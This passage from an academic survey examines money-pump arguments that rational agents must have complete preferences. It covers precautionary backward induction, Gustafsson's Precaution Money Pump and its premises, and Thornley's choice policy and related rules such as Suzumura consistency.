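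An agent could avoid the missed gain by betting as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, here 45 percent. Elga replies that the agent would then have to set an exact price of $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. He argues that evidence too thin to justify an exact probability is also too thin to justify an exact price.

Elga then considers three ways to keep each bet optional on its own while ruling out the refusal of both. On the first, the agent's choice changes its beliefs. Refusing the bet against rain narrows its probability range for rain to between 60 and 80 percent, so it then wants the bet on rain, even without a plan to take it. Elga objects that the agent has no new evidence about the weather. On this proposal, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make someone confident of rain, and choosing a suede jacket would make them confident that it would stay dry.

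The other two proposals do treat the choices as parts of a whole. On one, an agent who refuses the first bet thereby forms a plan to accept the second, and must carry it out. On the other, which Elga adapts from Caspar Hare and Brian Weatherson, a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. Elga gives the same objection to both. Sally, who cares only about money, is deciding whether to accept the bet on rain. In one situation she has already refused the bet against rain, and in the other she was never offered it. Her beliefs and possible payoffs are the same in both, so he thinks that rationality must require the same of her. But both proposals allow her to refuse the bet on rain only in the second situation.

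Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that the principles of rationality behind Elga's argument are too strong. They take the main question to be whether someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they argue that such a person can.

Sally's case assumes that what she has already passed up makes no difference to what she should do now. This assumption is decision-tree separability, and anyone who rejects it can also reject Elga's objection. A defender of gaps who accepts it can still look for a reason to take the first bet. Suppose the agent will be free to take or refuse the second bet whatever it does with the first. If it takes the first bet, which is against rain, it will finish with either that bet alone or a sure $5. If it refuses, it will finish with either the bet on rain alone or nothing. It prefers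 $5 to nothing, and it does not prefer either result of refusing to either result of accepting. A cautious agent therefore has a reason to take the first bet, after which it can no longer finish with nothing. It needs no plan for the second bet and does not have to consider anything it has given up.

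## Backward induction when neither option is preferred

The cautious agent that faced Elga's two bets considered everything it might do about the second bet, rather than predicting what it would do. Backward induction usually requires a definite prediction, which an agent can make if it has a strict preference at every later node. If it has a preference gap at one of those nodes, its preferences do not determine what it will choose there.

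In the single-souring tree, the second node offers the orange (B) and the apple less a dollar (A−). If the agent would keep the orange, its first choice is in effect between A and B, and it may swap. If it would buy the apple back, its first choice is in effect between A and A−, and it should refuse. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) note in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that backward induction sometimes does not require predicting the later moves, because one move is preferable whatever they would be. Keeping the apple is not such a move, since the agent prefers the apple to A− but not to the orange.

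Indifference at the second node would not cause this problem. If an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between two options, it prefers the same things to both. So its first choice would be the same however it broke the tie.

### Three ways to look ahead

A permissive agent may make a first move if permitted later choices could lead to an acceptable result. A result is acceptable if the agent can't reach one it prefers through permitted choices. In the single-souring tree, the agent may swap the apple for the orange because it might then keep the orange. But after the swap it may also buy the apple back, so this method allows the loss.

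Gustafsson proposes a more careful method, which he calls precautionary backward induction. For any option X, let R(X) be the set of prospects that the agent could reach by choosing X and then making only choices that are not irrational. It is irrational to choose X over Y if both of these conditions hold:

- for some x in R(X) and some y in R(Y), y ≻ x;
- for no x in R(X) and y in R(Y), x ≻ y.

In other words, the agent must not take a risk of something worse when it has no chance of something better. At the first node of the single-souring tree,

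R(swap) = {A−, B} and R(keep) = {A}.

Swapping could leave the agent with either A− or B. The agent prefers A to A− and does not prefer B to A, so swapping is irrational and the agent keeps A.

The same rule can require a trade. In the single-sweetening tree, swapping can lead to the orange or to an apple and a dollar (A+), while refusing leads to the apple alone (A). The agent prefers A+ to A and does not prefer A to either result of swapping, so it must swap. The cautious agent accepted the first of Elga's bets for the same reason.

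The third method is the splitting procedure, from Rabinowicz's *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995). Geir Asheim used a similar idea in game theory two years later. The agent solves the decision tree once for each choice it might make where it prefers neither option, then picks the best solution. If it would buy the apple back, the solution is to keep the apple. If it would keep the orange, it may either keep the apple or swap. The agent prefers neither fruit to the other, so it may plan for either.

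Splitting allows the same first moves as the permissive method in this tree, but it makes a further assumption about the second move. In *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, Rabinowicz (1995) explains that an agent can expect to carry out a plan as long as it has no reason to depart from it. An agent that swaps to keep the orange has no reason to depart from that plan at the second node, so it keeps the orange.

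The table shows which final outcomes each method allows the agent to reach. It includes the dual-souring tree, in which the agent first picks between two branches, one offering a choice between A− and B and the other a choice between B− and A.

| Method | Souring tree | Sweetening tree | Dual-souring tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | A, B or A− | B or A+ | A, B, A− or B− |
| Precautionary | A | B or A+ | A, B, A− or B− |
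| Splitting, with the plan carried out | A or B | B or A+ | A or B |

Precaution does not help in the dual-souring tree because each branch could turn out better or worse than the other. Splitting does better in the table, but only if the agent carries out its plan. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves that splitting alone does not make every agent with incomplete preferences opportunistic.

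Rabinowicz accepts that splitting is unsuitable if the agent might depart from its plan when it has no preference either way. He suggests that it could then treat the tied moves as equally likely. He had ties between equally good moves in mind, but an agent with a gap could try the same thing. Suppose it is undecided between two rankings. On one, the orange is worth $2 more than the apple, and on the other $2 less. If it thinks it would buy the apple back with probability q, then swapping is worth this much more than keeping the apple:

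- on the first ranking, 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q dollars;
- on the second, −2(1 − q) − q = q − 2 dollars.

The second figure is always negative, but the first is positive whenever q is below 2/3. At even odds, the agent therefore has no preference between swapping and keeping the apple. It may swap, and if it does, it has a 1/2 chance of taking the loss.

Gustafsson argues that swapping has a possible downside and no possible upside, since it cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to the apple. That is true of the agent's overall preferences. But on one of the two rankings it is undecided between, the orange would be a gain of $2, so an agent that refuses to swap as a precaution gives up that possible gain.

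Gustafsson also defines a weaker rule, dominance backward induction, which would let the agent swap. It forbids choosing X over Y only if everything in R(Y) is at least as preferred as everything in R(X), and something in R(Y) is strictly preferred to something in R(X). This rule is equivalent to precaution for agents with complete preferences, but the two differ in the single-souring tree because A is not at least as preferred as B. Someone could therefore accept dominance reasoning and still reject precaution. Gustafsson argues separately that precaution is rationally required in trees like this one, and his pump based on it forces the agent to pay.

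### An agent that knows its own habits

Suppose an agent always keeps what it has when it has no preference, and knows this about itself. If it swaps the apple for the orange, it is certain that it will then keep the orange. It is in effect choosing between the apple and the orange, so it seems to need no precaution.

Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution does not depend on what the agent expects to do. Its premises should be just as plausible for an agent that is certain it will keep the orange. He suspects that the objection seems convincing because people confuse it with a different one, that an agent with such a habit would be irrational to break it. If breaking the habit were irrational, A− would not be a rationally allowed outcome of swapping, and precaution would not rule out the swap. But whether the second choice is rational would then depend on something other than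 the outcomes the agent can still reach, which violates decision-tree separability.

He later considers an agent that has adopted a plan and is rationally required to follow it unless it prefers not to. He finds it hard to see what would be irrational about departing from the plan if the agent does not prefer following it. In the single-souring tree, the agent loses its only reason to rule out A− when it makes the swap.

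This is a good reason to think that buying the apple back is not irrational. But an agent that relies on its habit need not disagree. It only predicts that it won't buy the apple back, just as someone who always orders the soup can predict their order without thinking the salad would be irrational. With strict preferences, an agent that trusts its own rationality expects to do what rationality requires, so backward induction can use either the agent's prediction or the rational requirement to settle a later choice. With a preferential gap, the agent may expect to take only some of the options that rationality permits, and precautionary backward induction considers all the permitted options.

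Gustafsson allows that the rationality of a choice can depend on what the agent believes about its later choices, and denies only that it can depend on what the agent will in fact do. Defenders of gaps can therefore accept separability and still hold that an agent confident of its habit may swap, but they must then reject another premise of the argument for precaution. The obvious candidate is the claim that swapping and then buying back always violates a requirement of rationality, even if the agent had every reason to expect that it would keep the orange.

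### Levi on hard choices

Isaac Levi developed a theory of choice for agents whose values or beliefs conflict, most fully in *Hard Choices* (1986). The agent can act without resolving the conflict. It considers every resolution it has not ruled out, and each one gives a complete ranking of the options by expected utility. Levi called an option E-admissible if it comes top in at least one of these rankings.

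Levi's rule is stricter than maximality. Suppose someone's probability for rain is the range from 25 to 75 percent, and they can choose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, or 40 cents. At least one of the tickets is worth 50 cents or more whatever the probability of rain, so the 40 cents is never the best option and Levi's rule excludes it. Maximality allows it because neither ticket is worth more than 40 cents at every probability in the range.

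The rules give the same result when only two options are left. At the second node of the single-souring tree, both options are admissible because the orange is top on one of the agent's rankings and the apple less a dollar is top on another. But Levi allowed a further test when several options are admissible, such as comparing their worst possible results, though he did not think that passing it made an option preferred.

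An agent that uses such a test can sometimes predict its later choice even when it will prefer neither option. Suppose the person above has $10 and can swap it for a ticket that pays $20 if it rains. If they swap, they can then sell the ticket for $9. The ticket is worth between $5 and $15 to them, so both options are admissible at the second node. The worst result of keeping the ticket is $0, while the worst result of selling it is $9, so they would sell. Foreseeing this, they keep their $10. They avoid the $1 loss by ordinary backward induction, without a rule of precaution.

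Backward induction is also a practical way to find plans when there are too many to compare directly. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) studies a version that carries all surviving plans back from later nodes and compares them at each earlier node. It proves that, for maximality and E-admissibility, this method selects the same plans as direct comparison. In the single-souring tree, A− and B both survive at the second node. At the first node, A eliminates A−, leaving A and B, as would comparing all three plans at the start.

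The method does not work for Γ-maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Nor does it work for interval dominance, which rejects an option only if its highest expected value is below another option's lowest. Γ-maximin ranks all options, whereas interval dominance, like maximality and E-admissibility, leaves some pairs unranked. But Γ-maximin and interval dominance both violate independence, unlike maximality and E-admissibility, for which the method works. Even for those two, the result concerns which plans the agent should consider acceptable at the start, and does not guarantee that an agent that has swapped will keep the orange.

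### Giving up ordering or giving up independence

In *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, Seidenfeld (1988) argued that agents who violate independence fall into a kind of incoherence when they make a series of choices, while agents who give up only ordering, as in Levi's theory, do not.

Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. But they prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of nothing mixed into each option, so these preferences violate independence.

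Someone with these preferences must choose between two branches. On each, they have an 11 percent chance of reaching a second choice, and otherwise win nothing. On the first branch, the second choice is between the sure million and the gamble. On the second branch, it is between the gamble and nothing, and they pay a small fee whatever happens. They know they would take the million on the first branch and the gamble on the second. They are therefore choosing between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, less the fee, and they choose the second branch.

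If we replace the gamble on the second branch with a sure sum that they consider equally good, that sum must be less than $1 million, because they prefer $1 million to the gamble. The second branch now offers an 11 percent chance of less than $1 million, minus a fee, so they choose the first branch instead. Replacing one prize with another that they consider equally good has reversed their first choice.

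Seidenfeld regards this as incoherent. He holds that a plan should stay acceptable when one of its options is replaced by another and the agent is indifferent between the two. Levi's theory meets this condition if indifference means that two options have the same expected utility on every ranking the agent has not ruled out. Replacing one with the other then does not change any plan's expected utility on any of those rankings.

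However, the condition applies only to indifference. If an agent in the single-souring tree plans to swap and keep the orange, replacing the orange with A− makes the plan unacceptable, even though the agent has no preference between the orange and A−. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore pass Seidenfeld's test and still be permitted to take a sure loss, as in the dual-souring tree.

The test is controversial. Edward McClennen objected that the substitution principle is too close to independence to be used in an argument for it. Rabinowicz, in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, calls it a natural complaint that the principle begs the question. Seidenfeld answered with a proof that, for agents whose preferences do not change, the principle follows from two others. One is that the agent's choices among feasible plans all reflect a single preference ordering. The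 other is that the agent uses backward induction to work out which plans are feasible.

The proof relies on trees in which the agent will later choose between equally good options, so it matters how the agent predicts that choice. Suppose the second branch offers both the gamble and the equivalent sum. The agent will be indifferent between them if it reaches that choice, but at the start it prefers planning to take the gamble, because it prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of the smaller sum. If it uses splitting, both plans are feasible, so it can adopt the one it prefers and will have no reason to depart from it later. It then violates the substitution principle while following backward induction and a single preference ordering.

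Rabinowicz concludes that Seidenfeld's proof is invalid both under splitting and when the tied options are treated as equally likely. He also argues that, under a more liberal test of which plans are feasible, an agent that violates independence has no reason to accept the ordering premise. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* agrees that the argument depends on how to model later choices between options the agent is indifferent between, but finds it much more persuasive once this is clear.

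Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue against violating independence in another way. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in a pattern that violates independence. Elga and Gustafsson argue that under general conditions such an agent will give up, for no gain, something it could have kept for free. Their argument does not assume that a rational agent would expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

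## The Precaution Money Pump, which forces a payment

In the single-souring tree, precautionary backward induction protects an agent with a preference gap by making it keep its apple. But in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the same reasoning makes the agent pay for its own apple at the first offer, although it could keep the apple for free by refusing every offer. His case for completeness depends on this pump.

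### Four offers

The pump uses the apple (A), the apple less one dollar (A−) or two dollars (A−−), the orange (B), and the orange less a dollar (B−). The agent's preferences are:

A ≻ A− ≻ A−− ∥ B ≻ B− ∥ A ∥ B ∥ A−.

The agent would rather not pay for either an apple or an orange, but none of these charges makes it prefer one fruit to the other. It starts with the apple and knows that it will get up to four offers. The offers stop as soon as it accepts one.

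1. Pay a dollar and keep the apple (A−), or go on.
2. Pay two dollars and keep the apple (A−−), or go on.
3. Swap the apple for the orange (B), or go on.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay a dollar (B−), or keep the apple (A).

Backward induction starts with the fourth offer. The agent has no preference between the apple and the orange less a dollar, so neither choice would be irrational. If it declines the orange at the third offer, it could end up with either. It prefers the orange to the orange less a dollar, and it does not prefer the apple to the orange. Declining the orange could turn out worse than taking it and could not turn out better, so the agent must take the orange.

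At the second offer, the agent is in effect choosing between the apple less two dollars and the orange. It has no preference between them, so again it could choose either. Turning down the first offer could therefore leave it with either one. It prefers the apple less one dollar to the apple less two, and it does not prefer the orange to the apple less one dollar. By the same reasoning as before, it must accept the first offer and pay the dollar.

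The pump is made of two single-souring trees, one inside the other. In the last two offers, the agent can have an orange for free or risk paying a dollar for one. Since the agent would take the free orange, the first two offers amount to a choice between paying a dollar for the apple and risking having to pay two dollars. Precaution protects the agent from the larger payment in each tree, but it leads the agent to pay a dollar when the trees are combined.

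The exploiter also avoids the earlier pumps' risk of having to hand over an orange, because a precautionary agent accepts the first offer.

Gustafsson adds that the exploiter can get a large sum by adding earlier rounds of offers, as long as small differences in money do not change the pattern of preferences. Suppose the agent first gets four new offers, each costing a dollar more than its counterpart in the original pump, and enters the original pump only if it refuses all four. It knows that the original pump would leave it with the apple and a dollar poorer, so it pays two dollars at the first new offer, for the same reasons that it would have paid one in the original pump. With 25 rounds of four offers, it pays $25 at the first offer.

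### Which agents have to pay

Agents with the same preferences do very differently in this tree, depending on how they choose.

| How the agent chooses | Possible final outcomes |
|---|---|
| Precautionary backward induction | A− |
| Dominance backward induction | A, A−, A−−, B or B− |
| Splitting, with the plan carried out | A or B |
| Naive choice with maximality | A, B or B− |
| Myopic choice | A, B or B− |
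| Trades only for what it strictly prefers | A |

A myopic agent turns down the first two offers because it prefers its apple to the apple minus a dollar or two. It may end up with the orange minus a dollar, but it never pays for the apple. An agent that uses the weaker rule of dominance may pay at the first offer, but does not have to.

So only the precautionary agent has to pay, which means the pump forces a payment only if rationality requires precaution. This does not refute the argument, which is about agents that are rational apart from their preference gaps. Myopic and naive agents can still make both trades in the single-souring tree, so they are poor examples of such agents.

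### Deriving the rule of precaution

Gustafsson derives a narrow version of precaution, which he calls Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, rather than simply assuming precaution. Suppose an agent knows that it can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a soured version of X. If it prefers X to the soured X and does not prefer Y to the soured X, the rule requires it to take X now.

The derivation has four premises:

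- The Irrationality of Single Sourings. In a tree like this, moving on and then taking the soured X violates a requirement of rationality.
- The Principle of Rational Decomposition. If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, but a sequence of its choices violates a requirement of rationality, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
- The Principle of Future-Choice Independence. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later. The same goes for the beliefs and preferences it has at the time.
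- Decision-tree separability. What it is rational to choose at a point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

Suppose an agent in the single-souring tree swaps its apple for the orange, keeps the orange, and violates no requirement of rationality. Then its beliefs and preferences are not irrational. If it had bought the apple back instead, its beliefs and preferences up to that point would have been the same, and by Future-Choice Independence they would still not have been irrational.

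But making both trades would have violated a requirement of rationality, by the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Rational Decomposition implies that at least one of the trades would have been irrational. The second could not have been, because the agent could no longer get the unsoured apple and had no preference between the two things it could get. So the first would have been irrational. By Future-Choice Independence, the first trade cannot be irrational only when the second follows. It was therefore irrational even though the agent kept the orange, which contradicts the supposition.

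Gustafsson defends Rational Decomposition by pointing out that nobody chooses a whole sequence at once. If a requirement ruled out the sequence but none of the choices in it, an agent could violate the requirement without doing anything wrong at any moment, and it is hard to see how such a requirement could guide anyone. If it ruled out the choice that completes the sequence, that choice would be irrational, and the principle would hold. He makes the same point against Rabinowicz, whose proposed counterexample is the agent undecided between two rankings.

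Familiar counterexamples to similar principles about actions taken together do not apply to choices made in order. For example, it might be fine to press either of two buttons but disastrous to press both. When the choices are made in order, however, someone deciding about the second button already knows whether they have pressed the first. Another apparent counterexample is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in pain and ends up in agony. Gustafsson replies that the self-torturer's preferences are themselves irrational because they are cyclic.

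Gustafsson has changed his mind about Future-Choice Independence. In 2016 he argued that buying the apple back would make the earlier swap irrational, but that the swap would have been permissible if the agent had kept the orange. Ralf Bader made much the same suggestion in 2019. Gustafsson now finds it implausible that later events could determine whether a choice was rational when the agent made it. We do judge many risks regardless of how they turn out, as when we call someone reckless for driving home drunk even if they arrive safely. But the agent can decide to keep the orange, whereas the drunk driver cannot simply decide not to have an accident.

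One could try to argue that the second trade is the mistake, using what Gustafsson calls forward induction. An agent that reasons this way assumes that its past choices were rational, so it would have to keep the orange, because buying the apple back would make the swap a mistake. Gustafsson answers that by then the apple is a sunk cost. An agent that ends up with the apple minus a dollar should regret the first trade, when it turned down the apple it could have kept for free. It has no reason to regret the second, in which it gave up nothing it preferred to what it got.

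The derivation also assumes that when an agent has a preference gap between its only two remaining options, neither choice is irrational. An agent that treats Isaac Levi's further test of worst possible results as binding might reject this assumption in some cases. The test depends only on the options the agent still has, so it is compatible with separability. However, it does not decide between the apple and the orange, because neither has uncertain results to compare.

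### The remaining premises

Anyone who accepts Minimal Unidimensional Precaution as it stands does not need the first three premises of the derivation. The argument for completeness still requires separability and six other assumptions.

| Premise | In plain words | How secure it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A preference gap survives some worsening of at least one of the two options. | True by stipulation |
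| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | For a rational agent, a gap that survives some worsening of one option also survives some worsening of the other. | Doubtful in borderline cases |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally. | Widely accepted in this limited form, though some prefer sticking to a plan |
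| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. | Seldom the main target |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force a violation of rationality in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. | Open to general objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent could face these four offers. | Hard to deny |

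The argument needs Symmetry because each fruit must be able to lose a little value without the agent coming to prefer the other. If any charge on the orange, however small, made the agent prefer the apple, the agent would keep the apple at the fourth offer. Going on at the third offer would then no longer risk a loss, so precaution would require the agent to refuse both payments for its own apple.

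Some models of incomplete preference, including Bewley's, violate Symmetry. In Bewley's model, a person prefers one option to another only when every probability in their range supports that preference. Suppose someone's probability for rain ranges from 25 to 75 percent, and they can choose either $25 or a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The ticket is worth between $25 and $75. They have no preference between the two, because the ticket is worth the same as the cash at the bottom of the range and more everywhere else. They still have no preference if the ticket costs a dollar, but they prefer the ticket if the cash is reduced by a dollar instead.

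This gap survives a small loss on only one side, but it exists only because the cash exactly matches the bottom of the range. The same person also has a gap between the ticket and $50, which survives a small loss on either side. An agent could escape the pump this way only if all its gaps were borderline cases like the first.

It is therefore better to challenge decision-tree separability and the premises behind precaution. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, since they depend on substantive assumptions. It describes one assumption of the argument for completeness as crucial and probably false.

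### Reasoning about nodes after a mistake

To solve the tree, the agent had to predict what it would do at the third and fourth offers. It would reach those offers only by irrationally turning down the first, so it might reasonably distrust its predictions. The game theorist Ken Binmore made this argument about backward induction in general.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoided this problem in their pump for cyclic preferences because backward induction there prescribes, at every node, a choice that ends the tree. The Precaution Money Pump lacks this feature, since the agent may go on at the second offer and then face a third. Gustafsson nevertheless shows that it is enough to make the weaker assumption that the agent is rational, and trusts its own rationality, at nodes it can reach without choosing irrationally. His proof rules out the later nodes one at a time.

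1. Suppose the agent could reach all four offers without choosing irrationally. At the fourth, it could then take either the apple or the orange less a dollar. Precaution would make it irrational to go on at the third offer, so the agent could not reach the fourth without choosing irrationally. This contradicts the supposition. Going on must therefore be irrational at one of the first three offers.
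2. Suppose it could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. Going on must then be irrational at the third offer, so the agent would take the orange there. At the second offer, it could either pay two dollars or go on and get the orange. Precaution would then make it irrational to go on at the first offer, which is another contradiction. So going on must be irrational at the first offer or the second.
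3. Suppose it could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. Going on must then be irrational at the second offer, so the agent would pay two dollars there. But it would rather pay one dollar at the first offer, so going on at the first offer would be irrational. This contradicts the supposition too.

It is therefore irrational for the agent to go on at the first offer, so the agent pays. No step of the argument relies on what the agent would do after an irrational choice.

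Elga and Gustafsson use the same limited assumption in their pump for agents that dislike ambiguity. Their agent holds a slightly soured prospect, X−. It can pay a further small charge and stop, or find out whether some proposition is true and then choose between X− and Y. At the start it would rather pay the charge than end up with Y. But it knows that it will prefer Y to X− whatever it finds out, so it pays the charge. Because the agent has a strict preference at each later node, the argument needs no rule of precaution. This pump can exploit agents with complete preferences, although they are immune to the Precaution Money Pump. Elga and Gustafsson add that such agents are also immune to the set-ups in Gustafsson's later paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*. They cite that paper and his book for the claim that incomplete preferences expose an agent to money pumps.

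### Choosing well later

Critics answer that the precaution is unnecessary. The agent does not have to take the orange at the third offer to avoid paying a dollar for one, because it can go on to the fourth offer and keep its apple. The only danger there is that the agent will choose badly, and that is up to the agent.

But at that point the agent can get only the apple or the orange less a dollar, and it has no preference between them. Paying the dollar is a mistake only because the agent could have had the orange for free one offer earlier. A critic who says that the agent ought to keep the apple for this reason is letting an option that is no longer available affect the choice, which decision-tree separability forbids. The most natural form of the reply therefore denies separability.

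A critic who accepts separability must reject another premise. They could deny Future-Choice Independence by saying that going on is irrational only if the agent later pays for the orange. They could deny Rational Decomposition by saying that each choice is rational and only the combination is irrational. Or they could deny the Irrationality of Single Sourings by saying that an agent that fully expected to keep the apple violates no requirement even if it ends up paying for the orange. The apparent safety of going on does not by itself settle which of the four premises is false.

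There is a reason to doubt the Irrationality of Single Sourings at the third offer. An agent that goes on at that offer and then pays a dollar for the orange has exchanged its apple for something it likes no less. Its only loss is that it missed a free orange, whereas an agent that swaps its apple and buys it back has paid for something it owned. Gustafsson himself denies that missing a sure gain always shows irrationality, because clearly rational agents can miss one when the offers never end. His premise avoids that example because it covers only trees with two choices. Still, a defender of gaps could accept that paying for one's own apple is irrational but deny that missing a free orange is.

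If going on at the third offer is not irrational, the pump would fail. An agent that refuses the first two offers might then end up with its apple for free, and it could not end up with anything it likes less than the apple minus a dollar. Precaution would therefore require it to refuse to pay.

Precaution also seems too strict when the agent can estimate how likely it is to choose badly. Suppose the agent is undecided between two rankings, one that values the orange at $5 less than the apple and one that values it at $5 more. Suppose also that it knows that it tosses a coin whenever the rankings disagree. The table gives the expected dollar value of each choice, counting the free apple as zero.

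| Offer | Accept, if the orange is worth $5 less | Refuse, if the orange is worth $5 less | Accept, if the orange is worth $5 more | Refuse, if the orange is worth $5 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | −6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | −5 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Second | −2 | −4 | −2 | 3.50 |
| First | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0.75 |

The rankings disagree at every offer. On the first ranking, refusing the third offer is worth $2 more than the orange, even if the agent then has a 50% chance of paying for the orange. Precaution still forbids refusing. An agent that relies on these figures instead of Precaution never has to pay, so the pump no longer forces a payment.

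That agent is still easy to exploit. It tosses a coin at each offer, so it pays one dollar for its apple half the time, pays two dollars a quarter of the time, and keeps the apple for free only one time in sixteen. A myopic agent with the same preferences would never pay for the apple.

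## Choice rules that take account of options already given up

Paying for the orange at the fourth offer of Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is a mistake only because the agent could have had it for free one offer earlier. An agent using backward induction ignores that earlier option, because it considers only what it can still reach. Two choice rules from 2023 take such options into account. Elliott Thornley proposed one in reply to the money-pump argument for completeness. The other, dynamic strong maximality (DSM), comes from *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

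### Thornley's policy

Thornley's agent follows a policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one that it strictly prefers. In the single-souring tree, an agent that has swapped its apple for the orange does not buy the apple back, because that would mean choosing A− after turning down A, which it prefers. It keeps the orange, although it still has no preference between the orange and A−.

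For the policy to help in the dual-souring tree, "turning down" an option has to include taking a branch from which the agent can no longer reach it. On the branch that offers A− or B, the agent has given up A, although nobody offered it A directly, so it must take B. On the branch that offers B− or A, it has given up B, so it must take A. Either way it gets a fruit without paying.

Thornley argues that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against a preference. His proof of the second claim makes three assumptions:

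- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- The agent can use backward induction.

He thinks the last two are fair because, if an agent lacked either, its loss could be due to ignorance or poor reasoning rather than its preferences.

Suppose the agent can take X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. The proof then runs as follows.

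1. If the agent goes on, it does not prefer X to both Y and Z. If it did, it would have foreseen that going on could only lead to something worse, and would have taken X.
2. Suppose the policy now requires it to act against a preference. The policy must forbid one of the options, say Y, and leave only Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. The policy forbids Y only if the agent prefers X to Y. Since it also prefers Y to Z, it prefers X to Z by transitivity.
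4. The agent therefore prefers X to both Y and Z, which contradicts the first step.

The proof extends to larger trees. Suppose several options remain and the policy allows at least one of them, Z. If the agent prefers another remaining option, Y, to Z, the policy must allow Y too. If the agent preferred an option it had turned down to Y, it would also prefer that rejected option to Z, and the policy would have forbidden Z. The same reasoning applies to any remaining option the agent prefers to Y, and so on. With finitely many options and no cycles, this process ends at an option that the policy allows and to which the agent prefers no other remaining option.

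This argument requires transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z. If it has turned down X, the policy forbids Y and leaves it with Z, although it prefers Y.

The other two assumptions ensure that the policy always allows at least one option. Suppose an agent swaps its apple for the orange, believing that no more offers will follow. It then learns that it must exchange the orange for either the apple less a dollar or the apple less two dollars. It prefers the apple it gave up to both, so the policy forbids both.

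Chance nodes can cause the same problem even when the agent knows the whole tree. Suppose someone who ranks prospects by expected value turns down $10 for a coin toss. Heads pays $30, and tails gives them a choice between $2 and $1. Since they would take the $2, the toss is worth

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16

dollars, and they are right to accept it. But if the coin lands tails, the policy as worded forbids both $2 and $1, because they prefer the $10 they turned down. This person's preferences are complete, so the problem has nothing to do with gaps. To avoid it, the policy would have to compare whole plans instead of final outcomes. The plan to accept the toss and take $2 on tails was the best one available at the start.

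### Gains that lie ahead

Thornley's policy, as worded, does not ensure that an agent in the single-sweetening tree gets an apple and a dollar (A+). The agent can get A+ only by first swapping its apple (A) for the orange (B). At the first node it has not turned anything down yet, so the policy lets it keep the apple, and it then has no more choices. Backward induction need not prevent this. An agent that expects to keep the orange after swapping is in effect choosing between A and B, so it may keep A and miss the chance of getting A+.

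The Precaution Money Pump exposes the same weakness. Suppose the agent refuses to pay a dollar for its own apple at the first offer. At the second, the policy forbids it to pay two dollars, because it has turned down A−. At the third, it may take the free orange or go on. If it goes on, the policy forbids it to pay a dollar for an orange, because it has turned down a free one, so it keeps its apple. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to either A or B.

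At the first offer, the agent can take A− or go on to get A or B, as in the sweetening tree with a dollar taken off each apple. The pump no longer forces the agent to pay for its own apple. But if the agent expects to take the orange later, it has no preference between paying and going on, so the policy alone still allows the payment. Adding precautionary backward induction would prevent it, because going on can no longer lead to anything worse than A− and might lead to A.

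Thornley gave a broader rule in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*. He described an agent with incomplete preferences as having several utility functions. The agent prefers Y to X when Y ranks at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. It must not make a sequence of trades if it prefers the result of another available sequence, but it may choose arbitrarily among the rest. He called this rule Caprice, after a similar rule by Brian Weatherson, whose *Decision making with imprecise probabilities* concerns agents with more than one probability function.

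Caprice amounts to applying maximality to whole sequences of trades. It implies the original policy and also requires the agent not to settle for an option if it will be able to get one it prefers. In the sweetening tree, the agent must therefore make the swap, since keeping A would mean giving up A+. In the Precaution Money Pump, it must refuse the first offer, since it can get A by refusing all four offers.

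The rule works only if "available" means available at the start. If an agent reapplied the rule at each node, considering only the sequences still open, it would be choosing naively and could still take the loss in the souring tree.

The original policy does secure some gains. Someone who refuses the first of Elga's two bets has turned down the sure $5 from accepting both. Because they prefer $5 to nothing, the policy forbids them to refuse the second bet as well. The policy helps here because they have already turned down the sure gain when they make their last choice. It doesn't help in the sweetening tree, where the only way to miss the gain is to stop before reaching it.

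### Suzumura consistency

DSM applies to a wider class of preferences than Thornley's proof, because it does not assume transitivity. It requires only that preferences satisfy Suzumura consistency, a condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. The condition rules out any cycle of weak preference that contains a strict one. More exactly, if

X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ,

then the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁.

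Mr. S.'s preferences among the three professorships violate this condition. Transitive preferences always satisfy it, because transitivity implies X₁ ≿ Xₙ, which rules out a strict preference for Xₙ over X₁. But some preferences that aren't transitive also satisfy it, such as those of an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z.

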